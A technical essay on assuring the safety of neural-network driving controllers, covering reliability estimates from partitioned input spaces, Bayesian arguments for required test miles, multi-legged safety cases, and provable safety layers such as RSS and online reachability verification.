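The example simply assumed that the proofs cover 90% of use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, propose a way to calculate a network's overall failure probability from evidence about small regions. They divide the input space into m cells and compute:

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here λ is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input, Opᵢ is the probability that this input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The Opᵢ values form the operational profile. Suppose three cells receive 90%, 9% and 1% of inputs and have misclassification probabilities of 0, 0.001 and 0.1. Then λ = 0 + 0.00009 + 0.001 = 0.00109, and 92% of this total comes from the rarest cell.

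Zhao, Huang and colleagues demonstrate the method on points in a square that belong to different classes:

1. **Divide the square.** They estimate from the data how far apart points of different classes lie, and choose cells small enough that each should have a single correct label. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. **Estimate the operational profile.** They place a smooth bump on each recorded point and add the bumps up, so cells near many recorded points receive a high probability.
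3. **Test each cell.** They draw random points from the cell and count how many the network misclassifies. Recorded points supply the correct label. If a cell has none, the network's own majority vote decides the label. If a cell contains conflicting labels, they set its failure probability to 1.
4. **Add up.** They multiply and sum the estimates, and carry their uncertainties through to the total.

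The method assumes that the recorded data represent real use and show how far apart the classes are. Within a cell, all inputs must share one correct label and be equally likely, and the network must do better than random guessing. The errors in the cell estimates must also be independent, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues admit is hard to justify. They also note that developers often over-represent rare classes to balance their training data, so the data may not reflect real use.

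| Data | Error on test data | Average over cells, equal weights | Estimate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense training data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| Small colour photographs | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The weights matter most for the digits, where they reduce the estimate from 10.7% to 3.7%. The results for the points are harder to interpret. If the test data represent real use, the error rate on those data is already a direct estimate of λ, yet the method's estimate for the sparse data is almost ten times lower. Zhao, Huang and colleagues attribute such low figures to the networks' robustness on simple data. The voting rule may also contribute, because an empty cell in which the network is consistently wrong counts as error-free.

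The reported uncertainty also needs checking. For the main example, the paper gives an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899. Its formula for the bound adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, which would give about 0.0088. The published bound is correct only if the figure listed as a variance is a standard deviation.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the method to a simulated underwater vehicle and to Jackal, a physical ground robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. They could not test every cell, so they drew recorded images at random, tested a small box around each one and weighted the results by the estimated operational profile. This appears to count each situation's frequency twice. If 90 of 100 recorded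 images show clear weather and 10 show fog, a random draw already reflects those shares. With equally large cells, weighting by the same shares again gives fog 0.01 / (0.81 + 0.01), or 1.2% of the total, instead of 10%. Failures in rare conditions would then nearly disappear from the estimate.

The method also covers only classification. Dong and colleagues leave object location, detection timing and tracking to later work. For a steering network, the developer would have to define a failure, such as an angle more than 0.84 degrees from the correct one, and know the correct angle in every cell. The developer would also have to convert the failure rate per image into a rate per mile. One wrong steering command in 10,000 may be harmless if the errors are scattered, but not if they come in runs of two seconds.

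### How little of image space a proof covers

The square has two dimensions. The smallest steering network tested by Ghalan and colleagues takes colour images of 84 by 28 pixels, so its input space has 7,056 dimensions. Suppose each colour value runs from 0 to 1 and a proof covers every image within ±0.01 of a reference image. This box is 0.02 wide in each dimension, so it fills the following share of the input space:

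0.02^7,056 ≈ 10^−11,988

A million such proofs, without any overlap, would raise the share to 10^−11,982.

Dong and colleagues suggest that a proof covering only part of a cell can also help, with the rest of the cell counted as failing. In two dimensions, a proved box 90% as wide as its cell covers 0.9² = 81% of the cell. In 7,056 dimensions, such a box covers only 0.9^7,056, or about 10^−323, of the cell, so the cell's estimated failure probability stays at practically 1.

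Volume is the wrong measure of the proofs' coverage. The usual argument is that real images occupy only a minute part of this space, since most combinations of pixel values look like static. Dong and colleagues likewise note that few small cells correspond to physically plausible images, and that fewer still can occur in a given application. Proofs that fill 10^−11,982 of the space could in principle contain 90% of the images that a car's camera records, but the developer has to show that they do.

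One test is to record new images and count how many fall inside a proved box. With boxes of this kind, the count would probably be close to zero. If camera noise changes each colour value independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, the chance that all 7,056 values stay within 0.01 of the noise-free image is 0.683^7,056, or about 10^−1,170. Even a second photograph from a parked car would therefore fall outside the box. With a fifth as much noise, nearly all photographs from the parked car would fall inside, but those taken after it moved would not, because a pixel that changes from asphalt to lane marking can easily shift by 0.4.

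The reply therefore works better for proofs that describe images through a few physical causes, such as fog strength or the inputs of a generative network. A developer who relies on it has to establish three things:

- The description covers every image the camera will record in the operational design domain, to within an error that the proof allows for.
- The probabilities of the conditions are known, including the rare ones.
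- The correct action is known throughout each cell.

The calculation can be large even when the description is short. Dividing four inputs into 50 intervals each gives 6.25 million cells, and dividing eight gives about 3.9 × 10¹³. Zhao, Huang and colleagues compressed the handwritten digits to eight numbers and needed 0.43 seconds per cell. At that rate, 3.9 × 10¹³ cells would take more than 500,000 years. They tested only the 170,000 most probable cells, which would take about 20 hours. They point out that compression makes the operational profile easier to learn but does not reduce the number of pixel cells, because robustness is a property of the pixels.

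With a generative network, the proof may leave very little uncovered, but the match between generated and real images then becomes part of A. In the invented example, almost all the doubt already came from A.

### Fewer miles from prior confidence

Road trials can support the overall claim directly, but 275 million miles without a death is a long distance to require before approval. A Bayesian calculation can reduce the distance by starting from the confidence already gained from proofs, simulations and reviews. However, it normally needs a complete probability distribution over every possible failure rate, and nobody knows enough about a new car to specify one. Any distribution chosen for convenience adds unjustified assumptions, which can dominate the result when failures are rare.

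Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this choice. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution consistent with those statements. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to automated vehicles. In its example, the assessor wants 95% confidence that a car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the human rate. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than the human rate.

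In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer and a 10% chance that it is only just worse than human drivers. The odds in its favour are therefore 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Clean driving has to multiply the odds by 19/9 ≈ 2.11. Over n miles without a death, they grow by a factor of exp((p − ε)n), where p is the human rate and ε is the target rate. The distance required is:

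n = ln 2.11 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million miles

With only 10% prior confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and must grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. The same formula gives the other rows of this table.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Death-free miles required |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
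| 95% | None |

The method therefore reduces the test miles needed only if prior confidence is above about 50%. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that the method could make the amount of testing feasible when confidence is already fairly high. The main question is then what could justify 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement before any road testing. Waymo's record through June 2026 shows about a 20-fold reduction in the frequency of crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with that expected of human drivers, and less than a sixfold reduction for injury crashes.

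Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing the prior mainly on parts of the car that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify conventionally. They would also consider how many similar systems that passed similar proofs turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Hardly any such experience exists for neural controllers. On the racing car, verified and unverified controllers did about equally well when few lidar rays were reflected.

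Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, describe how proofs about the network could supply a prior. If proofs cover all but a share ε of the inputs, and real inputs are spread evenly, the network's error rate is at most ε. The assessor holds this bound with some confidence θ below 100%, because the verification tool may be faulty or the inputs near a reference image may not all share its label. The paper calls determining θ rigorously an open challenge. For camera images, ε measured by volume is practically 1, so the bound gives no information about the error rate.

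With 90% prior confidence, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The classical method would require about 435 million miles after one death. The Bayesian figure is higher because the least favourable distribution now assumes that a safe car would have the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible, which Zhao, Salako and colleagues set at one in 10¹⁵ miles. A death would be extremely unlikely with such a car, so it counts as strong evidence that the car is unsafe. Raising the lowest possible rate to one in 10¹² miles would reduce the requirement to about 0.9 billion miles. An assessor therefore has to justify this lowest rate as carefully as the 90% prior confidence.

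The method also gives another way to credit miles driven before a software update. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the 69 million the old version needed because the assessor has no separate 90% prior for the new version, only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse. A longer clean record for the old version can eventually increase the requirement, because the old version then looks so safe that most of the remaining doubt is about whether the update made things worse.

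All these figures assume that miles are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to an assessor who doubts this, and finds that consecutive failures increase the amount of further testing required. The assumption matters because failures can cluster, as Waymo's closed-lane incidents did. The prior must also rest on evidence separate from the miles. If a developer tunes a simulator on road data, uses the simulator to justify the prior, and then updates the prior with the same data, those miles are counted twice.

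### Arguments with several legs

Safety engineers in other industries have long combined proofs and tests as separate arguments, called legs, for the same claim. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite the safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, which used two legs to support a claim about its protection software. The British defence standard 00-55 describes one leg based on logical proof and another based on statistics.

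A false claim is accepted only if both legs are misleading. Suppose each leg leaves 5% doubt. If they are independent, the combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If both could go wrong only through the same flaw, it remains 5%. The true value usually lies between the two, and Bloomfield and Littlewood consider full independence unlikely in practice. They allow that the combined doubt could be even lower than under independence when engineers design one leg specifically to avoid the known weaknesses of the other.

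They also warn against relying on diversity in general. Physicists around the world measured constants such as the speed of light for more than a century and checked one another's work, yet they were still overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements.

Littlewood and Wright's *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* analyses how much confidence an argument from verification adds to one from statistical testing. It models an idealised safety system with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain statements and the probabilities that connect them. A small network with invented numbers shows how a flaw shared by both arguments affects the added confidence. Suppose a vehicle is unsafe with probability 20% before any evidence, and the written requirement is wrong with probability 5%. Safe vehicles always pass both the proof and the tests. An unsafe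 vehicle passes each with probability 10% if the requirement is right, but always passes both if it is wrong.

| Evidence passed | Doubt, one shared requirement | Doubt, a separate requirement for each leg |
|---|---|---|
| Proof only | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Proof and tests | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Proof, tests and a third leg | 1.3% | 0.08% |

The third leg adds very little if it relies on the same requirement as the proof and the tests. If a vehicle passes both but is still unsafe, there is an 84% chance that the requirement was wrong, and the third leg cannot detect that error.

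The three kinds of evidence for a neural controller often depend on one another. For example, a proof about generated fog images needs evidence that the generator matches the camera, and the argument fails if either the proof or that evidence is wrong. When an argument needs three such results, each with 5% doubt, the total doubt can reach 15%. If the three were instead independent legs, each sufficient to support the claim alone, the doubt would be 0.0125%. Drives through real fog can form a separate leg because they would support the claim even if the proof were worthless. A developer should therefore state which results depend on one another before combining their doubts numerically.

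### What the three kinds of evidence share

Proofs, simulations and trials use different techniques, but the same company usually prepares all three from common material.

| Shared material | How one flaw can affect all three | A more independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A safe distance measured between centres ignores the car's shape in the proof, the simulator and the track test | Injury reports and insurance claims |
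| Domain definition | If nobody lists flooded roads, no proof covers them, no simulator contains them and no tester stages them | Records of all conditions met in ordinary traffic |
| Maps | The proof and the simulator use a map that lacks a new lane, and the trials avoid unmapped roads | A new survey by another team |
| Training data | The controller, the image generator and a learned simulator lack the same rare events, and testers choose routes from the same recordings | Recordings from other places, seasons and cameras |

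Road trials depend least on this material. Real traffic contains situations that nobody wrote down, and people notice a collision even if the written requirements miss it. This advantage disappears if testers stay on familiar routes and let software check the logs only for violations of the same requirements. Copying results from one kind of evidence into another adds further dependence, as in the robot handover study.

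Components inside the car can share weaknesses too. Suppose a camera network fails on one image in 1,000, and a separate detector misses one dangerous image in 1,000. Both fail on one image in a million if their errors are independent, but on one in 1,000 if the same dense fog causes all the errors.

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues discuss what kind of guarantee about a network can support a claim about the whole system. They consider the network's overall error rate sufficient if its failures are unrelated to those of other components. If the failures may coincide, they recommend a guarantee for the particular input, so that the analysis can follow what happens to the other components on that input.

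### What guarantee is achievable

Bensalem and colleagues consider a deterministic guarantee, meaning the complete absence of failures, infeasible in practice because the surroundings are uncertain. They aim for a statistical guarantee instead:

P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

For example, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the developer has more than 95% confidence that the network errs on at most one input in 1,000. A safety case has to distinguish between the two numbers because more data can reduce δ without improving the network, and a better network can have a lower error rate that nobody has yet demonstrated.

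Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a neural network can achieve even this by itself, so they propose running it alongside a monitor. The monitor groups recorded inputs, or the features that the network computes from them, into boxes where the network was right and boxes where it was wrong. When a new input falls into a box, the monitor accepts the network's decision if the network was right there and rejects it if the network was wrong. The developer needs one guarantee about the error rate inside each box and another about how often new inputs fall into any box. Bensalem and colleagues leave deriving a combined guarantee to future work.

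The amount of data required can be large. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the suggested tools, bounds how far the true error rate may exceed the observed one. With 1,000 independent inputs in a box and δ = 0.05 (a 5% chance that the bound is wrong), the margin is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or 3.9 percentage points. If the network made no errors on those inputs, the 3/r rule gives a tighter limit of 3/1,000, or 0.3%. These figures apply to one box, and if 100 boxes each have a 5% chance of a wrong bound, the developer cannot be 95% confident in all the bounds together. Reducing the chance for each box to 0.05% would restore that confidence, but would raise the limit for a box without errors from 0.3% to about 0.76%.

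### Assigning confidence to a whole safety case

A complete safety case also contains claims that no sampling formula covers, such as the claim that its list of hazards is complete. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess confidence by four criteria: whether the argument is logically sound, how probable its claims are, whether it survives deliberate challenge, and what risks remain. They aim for indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict.

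Bloomfield and Rushby present their newer method in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). Previously, they multiplied together their confidence in the sub-claims or, if the sub-claims might be related, added up the doubts. With 95% confidence in each of the seven sub-claims in the example of keeping a lane in fog, multiplication gives 0.95⁷ ≈ 70% confidence in the main claim, and adding the doubts leaves 65%. They no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because the results fall as the argument grows and take little account of its structure.

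The new method combines sub-claims differently depending on their purpose. When several kinds of evidence support the same claim in different ways, combining them can raise confidence. Sub-claims that cover different circumstances, such as the cells in the partition method, need another calculation. The older formulas still suit some steps in which the sub-claims build on one another. In the fog example, laps in real fog can strengthen the claim about the network's steering, but cannot make up for missing evidence about a failed steering motor.

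Each step in the argument can also have a side-claim, which records the conditions under which the reasoning is valid, such as the accuracy of a model or the independence of two tests. Bloomfield and Rushby say that these conditions are often the main source of the remaining doubt. The assumptions A of a proof about a neural controller belong in a side-claim, where a reviewer can see them next to the conclusion that depends on them.

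The numbers are subjective judgements, and some critics argue that they look more precise than they are. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this danger and cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, before which managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. They therefore assign probabilities only after checking the argument's logic and looking for ways to defeat it. Even then, they recommend using the figures mainly to compare the cost of further evidence with the confidence it would add, and to find weak parts of the argument.

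## Putting a provable safety layer around the network

Proofs about a neural controller cover few of the situations a car will meet, so much of the doubt in its safety case concerns the network. A developer can leave the network unproved and add a safety layer, a separate component that checks each action the network proposes and overrides it if the check fails. The proof then has to cover only the check and the fallback manoeuvre that replaces the rejected action. Selvaraj's proof takes this approach with a planner that may request any acceleration.

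The idea predates neural driving and appears in the simplex architecture, where a simple, trusted controller stands by to replace a complex one. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites the simplex architecture alongside newer safety layers for cars. ISO 26262 gives carmakers another reason to use such a layer. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, and lets developers divide a requirement between components. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses this rule to pair a planner that cannot meet any of these grades with a supervisor built to ASIL D, and demonstrates the approach on an autonomous racing car.

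A safety layer also makes the network easier to update. Retraining the network invalidates proofs about it, but a proof about the layer still holds if the layer, the car's physical behaviour and the proof's assumptions stay the same. In their survey *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) rated formal methods above simulation and road tests for the effort saved when software changes, but below both for the realism of their models.

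### One control cycle

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a layer that accepts paths from any planner, including a neural network. Each cycle has five steps:

1. **Propose.** The network plans a path for the next several seconds.
2. **Predict.** For each short time interval, the layer computes every place that each other road user could occupy without breaking traffic rules.
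3. **Find the last safe moment.** The layer compares the path with these regions and finds the latest point from which the car could still escape by braking or swerving.
4. **Plan a fallback.** From that point, it plans a manoeuvre that stays clear of all the regions and ends in a state where the car can remain safe, such as standing still in a suitable place.
5. **Decide.** If step 4 succeeds, the car may follow the network's path up to that point, with the new fallback attached. If it fails, the car keeps the plan from the previous cycle, which already ends in a fallback.

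The proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. In every later cycle it either receives a new safe plan or keeps the old one, so it always has a safe plan. The proof does not depend on how the network chose its path. If the fallback planner finds no answer, the car stays safe because the old plan is still valid.

In recorded city traffic, the prediction took 20.1 milliseconds on average and the fallback planner took 16.1. A car at 50 km/h travels about half a metre in the combined time.

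### A following distance with a proof

A much simpler check tests only whether the car is far enough behind the one ahead. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, made this check part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules they developed at the supplier Mobileye. RSS also covers cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and evasive action. It aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, though no rule could keep the car out of every accident, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it.

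The required distance is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the car's own speed and w is the speed of the car ahead. The car responds after ρ seconds, during which it may accelerate at a rate of at most a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car ahead brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response takes 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 m/s².

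| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Own car during the response, at its starting speed | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 m |
| Own car braking from 21 m/s | 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.1 m |
| Car ahead braking from 20 m/s | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25.0 m |
| Required distance | | 40.4 m |

If the gap falls below this distance, the car has 0.5 seconds to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one ahead, provided the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than B. When several cars are nearby, the layer computes an acceleration limit for each and applies the lowest.

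The proof assumes that b is smaller than B, so that the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped. If an engineer swaps the two braking values in the example, the formula gives a required distance of zero. But the following car closes in by about 1.9 m before its stronger brakes take effect, so it would hit a car 1 m ahead. Pek and Althoff use a separate formula for this case.

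A higher B allows for harder braking by the car ahead but requires a longer following distance. Raising B from 8 to 10 m/s² increases the distance to 45.4 m. With no limit on B, the layer has to allow for the car ahead stopping instantly and keep 65.4 m away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values because the values determine what a driver may assume about others.

Pek and Althoff objected that RSS lacked a formal specification. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) supplies one for following other cars and proves that it avoids collisions, using KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Prebet and colleagues used for a neural highway car. It then translates the model into Python code in steps that preserve the proof. Monitors measure how well simulated driving agrees with the model, and engineers can take counterexamples from simulation back to the model. This applies the corroborative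 method to the safety layer, whose rules people can read, but not to the network.

Suppose the car ahead is still doing 20 m/s but perception reports 22. The last term of the formula grows from 25 to 30.25 m, so the layer accepts a gap of 35.1 m. If the car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s² and the following car does only what the rule requires, they collide at about 6.5 m/s (15 mph). The proof is still correct, but one of its inputs is wrong. If perception misses the car ahead, the layer doesn't apply the formula.

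### Online verification with reachable sets

RSS gives a separate rule for each type of conflict. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, instead used reachability analysis while the car was driving, as the prediction in step 2 of the control cycle. This covers the physical motion of other road users, so it avoids the much harder analysis of a network in a control loop. Their goal was "legal safety", meaning that the car causes no accident whatever others do within the traffic rules.

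The calculation is fast because the models are simple. *The accident preventers* (2020), the Technical University of Munich's announcement of the work, explains that the modelled road users can move more freely than real ones. The computed regions are therefore too large, but they contain every position a real road user could lawfully reach. The software looks three to six seconds ahead.

Pek and Althoff report 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series and describe three in detail. The last column gives the highest sideways acceleration they measured.

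| Situation | What was physical | What was simulated | Fallback | Sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car in the lane | Foam car | Nothing in the traffic | Brake to a stop | Not given |
| Car cuts in and brakes hard | The BMW only | The other car | Swerve onto the shoulder | 4.1 m/s² |
| Pedestrian steps into the lane | Foam pedestrian | The pedestrian's movement | Swerve into the next lane, then stop | 4.8 m/s² |

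In the test with the stationary car, the researchers used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved. The layer still stopped the BMW in front of the obstacle. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) also reports tests with planners that ignored other traffic and with planners that used machine learning. In all these tests, the vehicle executed only safe paths.

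The car remained safe in all 127 experiments. Even if the experiments were independent and typical of real use, by the 3/r rule this result excludes only failure rates above about 2.4%. The experiments tested the fallback planner and the car's ability to follow its plans more thoroughly than they tested perception, because the researchers simulated the moving road users.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as lawful and physically possible. The experiments assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, which a running child easily exceeds, and that other vehicles accelerate at no more than 5 m/s². Applying the 5 m/s² limit to the braking of the car ahead in the RSS example would reduce the required distance from 40.4 to 25.4 m. The method can widen the region it predicts for a road user who breaks a rule, but by then the car may have little time left to respond.

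Pek and Althoff argue that if a collision happens despite the layer, the developer can show that someone else broke the rules. This helps settle liability, but it places no limit on the number of crashes. A developer who claims that a car is acceptably safe still needs evidence about how often other road users break the rules and how the car performs when they do.

### A neural network that computes the reachable sets

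More detailed vehicle models give tighter regions but take longer to analyse. In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) trained a network to replace the slow calculation. They used NNV, one of the tools tried on the Lego road, to compute how sets of vehicle states change from one step to the next, and trained the network on a million of these results. The network takes the centre and width of the range for each of eight quantities, such as position, speed and steering angle, and outputs the corresponding ranges one step later.

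| Measure | NNV | Neural operator |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step, one vehicle | 10.3 s | 0.099 s |
| Time per step, two vehicles | 11.7 s | 0.084 s |
| Share of NNV's position range covered after one step | 100% | 98.6% |
| Share covered after five steps | 100% | 95.1% |

The coverage figures are averages for the car under test in the single-vehicle experiments. They show that the faster method loses the guarantee, because its sets can leave out states the car can reach. If NNV's range is 10 m long and the missing 5% is all at the front, the car could be half a metre further ahead than the layer predicts. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete coverage could lead to a small probability of wrong verdicts.

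The network and NNV gave the same verdict in all 200 random test cases, half with one vehicle and half with two. At 95% confidence, the disagreement rate in cases of this kind is at most about 1.5%. A proof requires a rate of zero, and a car that checks its plan several times a second would soon make more than 200 checks.

The demonstration also lacked the inductive safety argument used for Pek and Althoff's car. It checked one second ahead and braked at 3 m/s² if the check failed, without first showing that braking would be safe. Stopping at that rate from 8 m/s, the highest starting speed in the tests, takes 2.7 seconds, which is longer than the period checked.

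A developer could restore the guarantee by proving a limit on the network's error and enlarging every output by that amount. But the network is a transformer, and current verification tools already struggle with much smaller ones. It would be easier to use the network to discard bad plans quickly, then confirm the chosen plan with a sound method. The hundredfold speedup is relative to NNV. Pek and Althoff's check already took about 36 milliseconds without a neural network, because it used simpler models with larger regions.

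### NVIDIA's two stacks

Some current products pair a neural driver with a conventional one. NVIDIA describes DRIVE AV as two stacks, or complete sets of driving software. One is an end-to-end AI stack that runs Alpamayo, a model that reasons about the scene step by step before proposing a path. The other is a "safety-certified" stack for perception and planning. An arbitration layer chooses between their paths.

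日経ビジネス電子版 reports that NVIDIA compresses a 34-billion-parameter version of Alpamayo to about 2 billion parameters for use on board. The trade publication Converge Digest likewise describes the large models as teachers for smaller ones, which developers must validate before putting them in vehicles. Test results for the large model therefore do not automatically apply to the smaller one that drives the car.

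NVIDIA's documents support some claims about this arrangement much better than others.

| Part | What NVIDIA documents | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Compliance with ISO 26262 at ASIL D, and isolation of faults | Whether a path computed without faults is safe |
| Conventional functions | Rule-based software, including automatic emergency braking | Whether a safe fallback exists in every situation |
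| Arbitration | A choice between two paths in real time | Whether it can ever choose an unsafe path |
| Cars with a supervising driver | Software that NVIDIA calls production-ready, with a US launch in the Mercedes-Benz CLA | How the system performs when nobody is supervising |
| Cars without a driver | An outside assessment of safety planning and test strategy | Whether the finished system is safe |

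The inspection company TÜV Rheinland made the assessment in the last row, as Topan, Anand and colleagues report in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*. NVIDIA calls its hardware a platform for "the path to L4". Level 4 means driving without human supervision in a limited domain.

NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo, and in its June 2026 account of the Halos operating system, NVIDIA promises guardrails within defined bounds. The Halos account gives no rule for switching to the fallback, no proof about the fallback and no figures for how often the guardrails intervene. Topan and colleagues describe one use of reachability analysis, in software that evaluates test drives afterwards. The analysis identifies which obstacles matter for safety, which helps to measure the system but does not constrain the car as it drives.

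The missing switching rule matters most. Suppose Alpamayo outputs a path that passes a parked van with little room to spare, and the conventional stack outputs one that stops behind it. An arbiter that weighs comfort, progress and risk might select the passing path, whereas one that first rejects every path without a proven fallback could select it only if it had such a fallback. Both designs have two stacks and an arbitration layer, but only the stricter one supports a proof like Pek and Althoff's. Whether Waymo's onboard checking layer could support such a proof is also in question, because that layer is AI-based.

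### What a safety layer costs

A layer that accounts for everything other road users might lawfully do will sometimes intervene unnecessarily. To measure this, Pek and Althoff recorded four manual drives along a 17 km route near Munich and ran the layer on the recordings. They reported the drive with the most interventions, in which 6,056 of 6,157 checks passed and the other 101 would have triggered the fallback. They reviewed all 101 and judged about half to be justified.

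| Reason for the fallback | Checks | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Great uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| Layer did not know who had right of way | 33 | No |
| Fallback planner failed to find an existing solution | 14 | No |
| A car ahead left the mapped area | 7 | No |

The 54 unjustified checks are 0.9% of the total. A drive took 23 minutes on average, so they add up to roughly 12 seconds per drive. The longest unjustified fallback lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by 30%. Better maps and right-of-way rules could remove most of these cases. But the figures come from a human driver, and a neural planner that drives closer to the limits could trigger the layer more often.

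Unnecessary braking can also cause harm that the proof does not cover. Pek and Althoff's layer ignores vehicles behind the car in its own lane, because their drivers have a duty to keep their distance. If the car brakes for no reason and the driver behind hits it, the car has still met its specification. Topan and colleagues give an illustrative target of one needless emergency stop at high speed per 10,000 hours.

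Switching to the fallback has its own risks. The layer must switch while the fallback still works, and switching at the last safe moment leaves no room for unexpected delay. In the RSS example, increasing the response time from 0.5 to 0.6 seconds adds 3.2 m to the required distance. If the computer takes 0.6 seconds but the formula still assumes 0.5, the proof no longer applies to the car. The road surface also matters. Pek and Althoff explain how to allow for errors in following the planned path by enlarging the obstacles, but they left this outside their main work. Pek lists an ASIL D version of the layer and the effect of disturbances on the fallback as subjects for future research.

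In some situations the layer has no safe fallback. Suppose another car cuts in 15 m ahead at 20 m/s and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². It stops after 25 m, which leaves the car behind 15 + 25 = 40 m to stop. With the guaranteed braking of 4 m/s², the car behind needs 65.4 m, so the proof does not cover this case. If its brakes can manage 8 m/s², it needs only 37.8 m and can just avoid the crash. The layer should therefore brake as hard as possible when the guarantee fails. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues point out that a car has to distinguish avoidable from unavoidable collisions, because it loses a chance to escape if it treats a crash as unavoidable too early and has less time to prepare for the impact if it recognises one too late.

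A safety layer guards only against the dangers in its specification. If it covers only the distance to other vehicles, it may let the car drive into a flooded road or a closed lane. Stopping is a poor fallback on a railway crossing, so the developer also has to specify where the car may stop.

### Bounding the errors of perception

The layer needs a list of road users with their positions and speeds, which neural networks usually help to produce. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view. Their prediction can allow for measurement errors, but another component has to supply how large those errors are. The proof covers only driving decisions, so the developer has to support the assumptions about perception separately.

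Redundant sensors are one way to support the safety layer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. They claim that this design can limit fatalities to one per billion hours of driving, and that validating it takes only about 100,000 hours of recorded data. A simple calculation gives similar figures. If each subsystem fails dangerously once in about 31,600 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the 3/r rule, about 95,000 hours without a failure support that rate for each subsystem.

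This reduction in testing is valid only if the two subsystems fail independently. If just 1% of one subsystem's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as dense fog, joint failures are about 300 times more frequent than the target. The same 95,000 hours of testing would probably include no joint failure, so the problem would go unnoticed. Confirming directly that the joint rate meets the target would take about three billion hours. The developer therefore needs a physical reason to expect the subsystems to fail from different causes, for example that radar measures speed without relying on visible light.

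A perception contract states how large an error the rest of the proof can tolerate. Krook and colleagues' pedestrian example included such a contract, which required the sensing error to stay within a bound. For the RSS example, a contract might limit perception to overestimating the speed of the car ahead by at most 1 m/s and the gap by at most 1 m. When perception reports 20 m/s, the layer calculates with 19 m/s and adds 1 m to the required gap. It therefore requires a measured gap of 43.8 m instead of 40.4 m, and the proof holds for every error within the contract.

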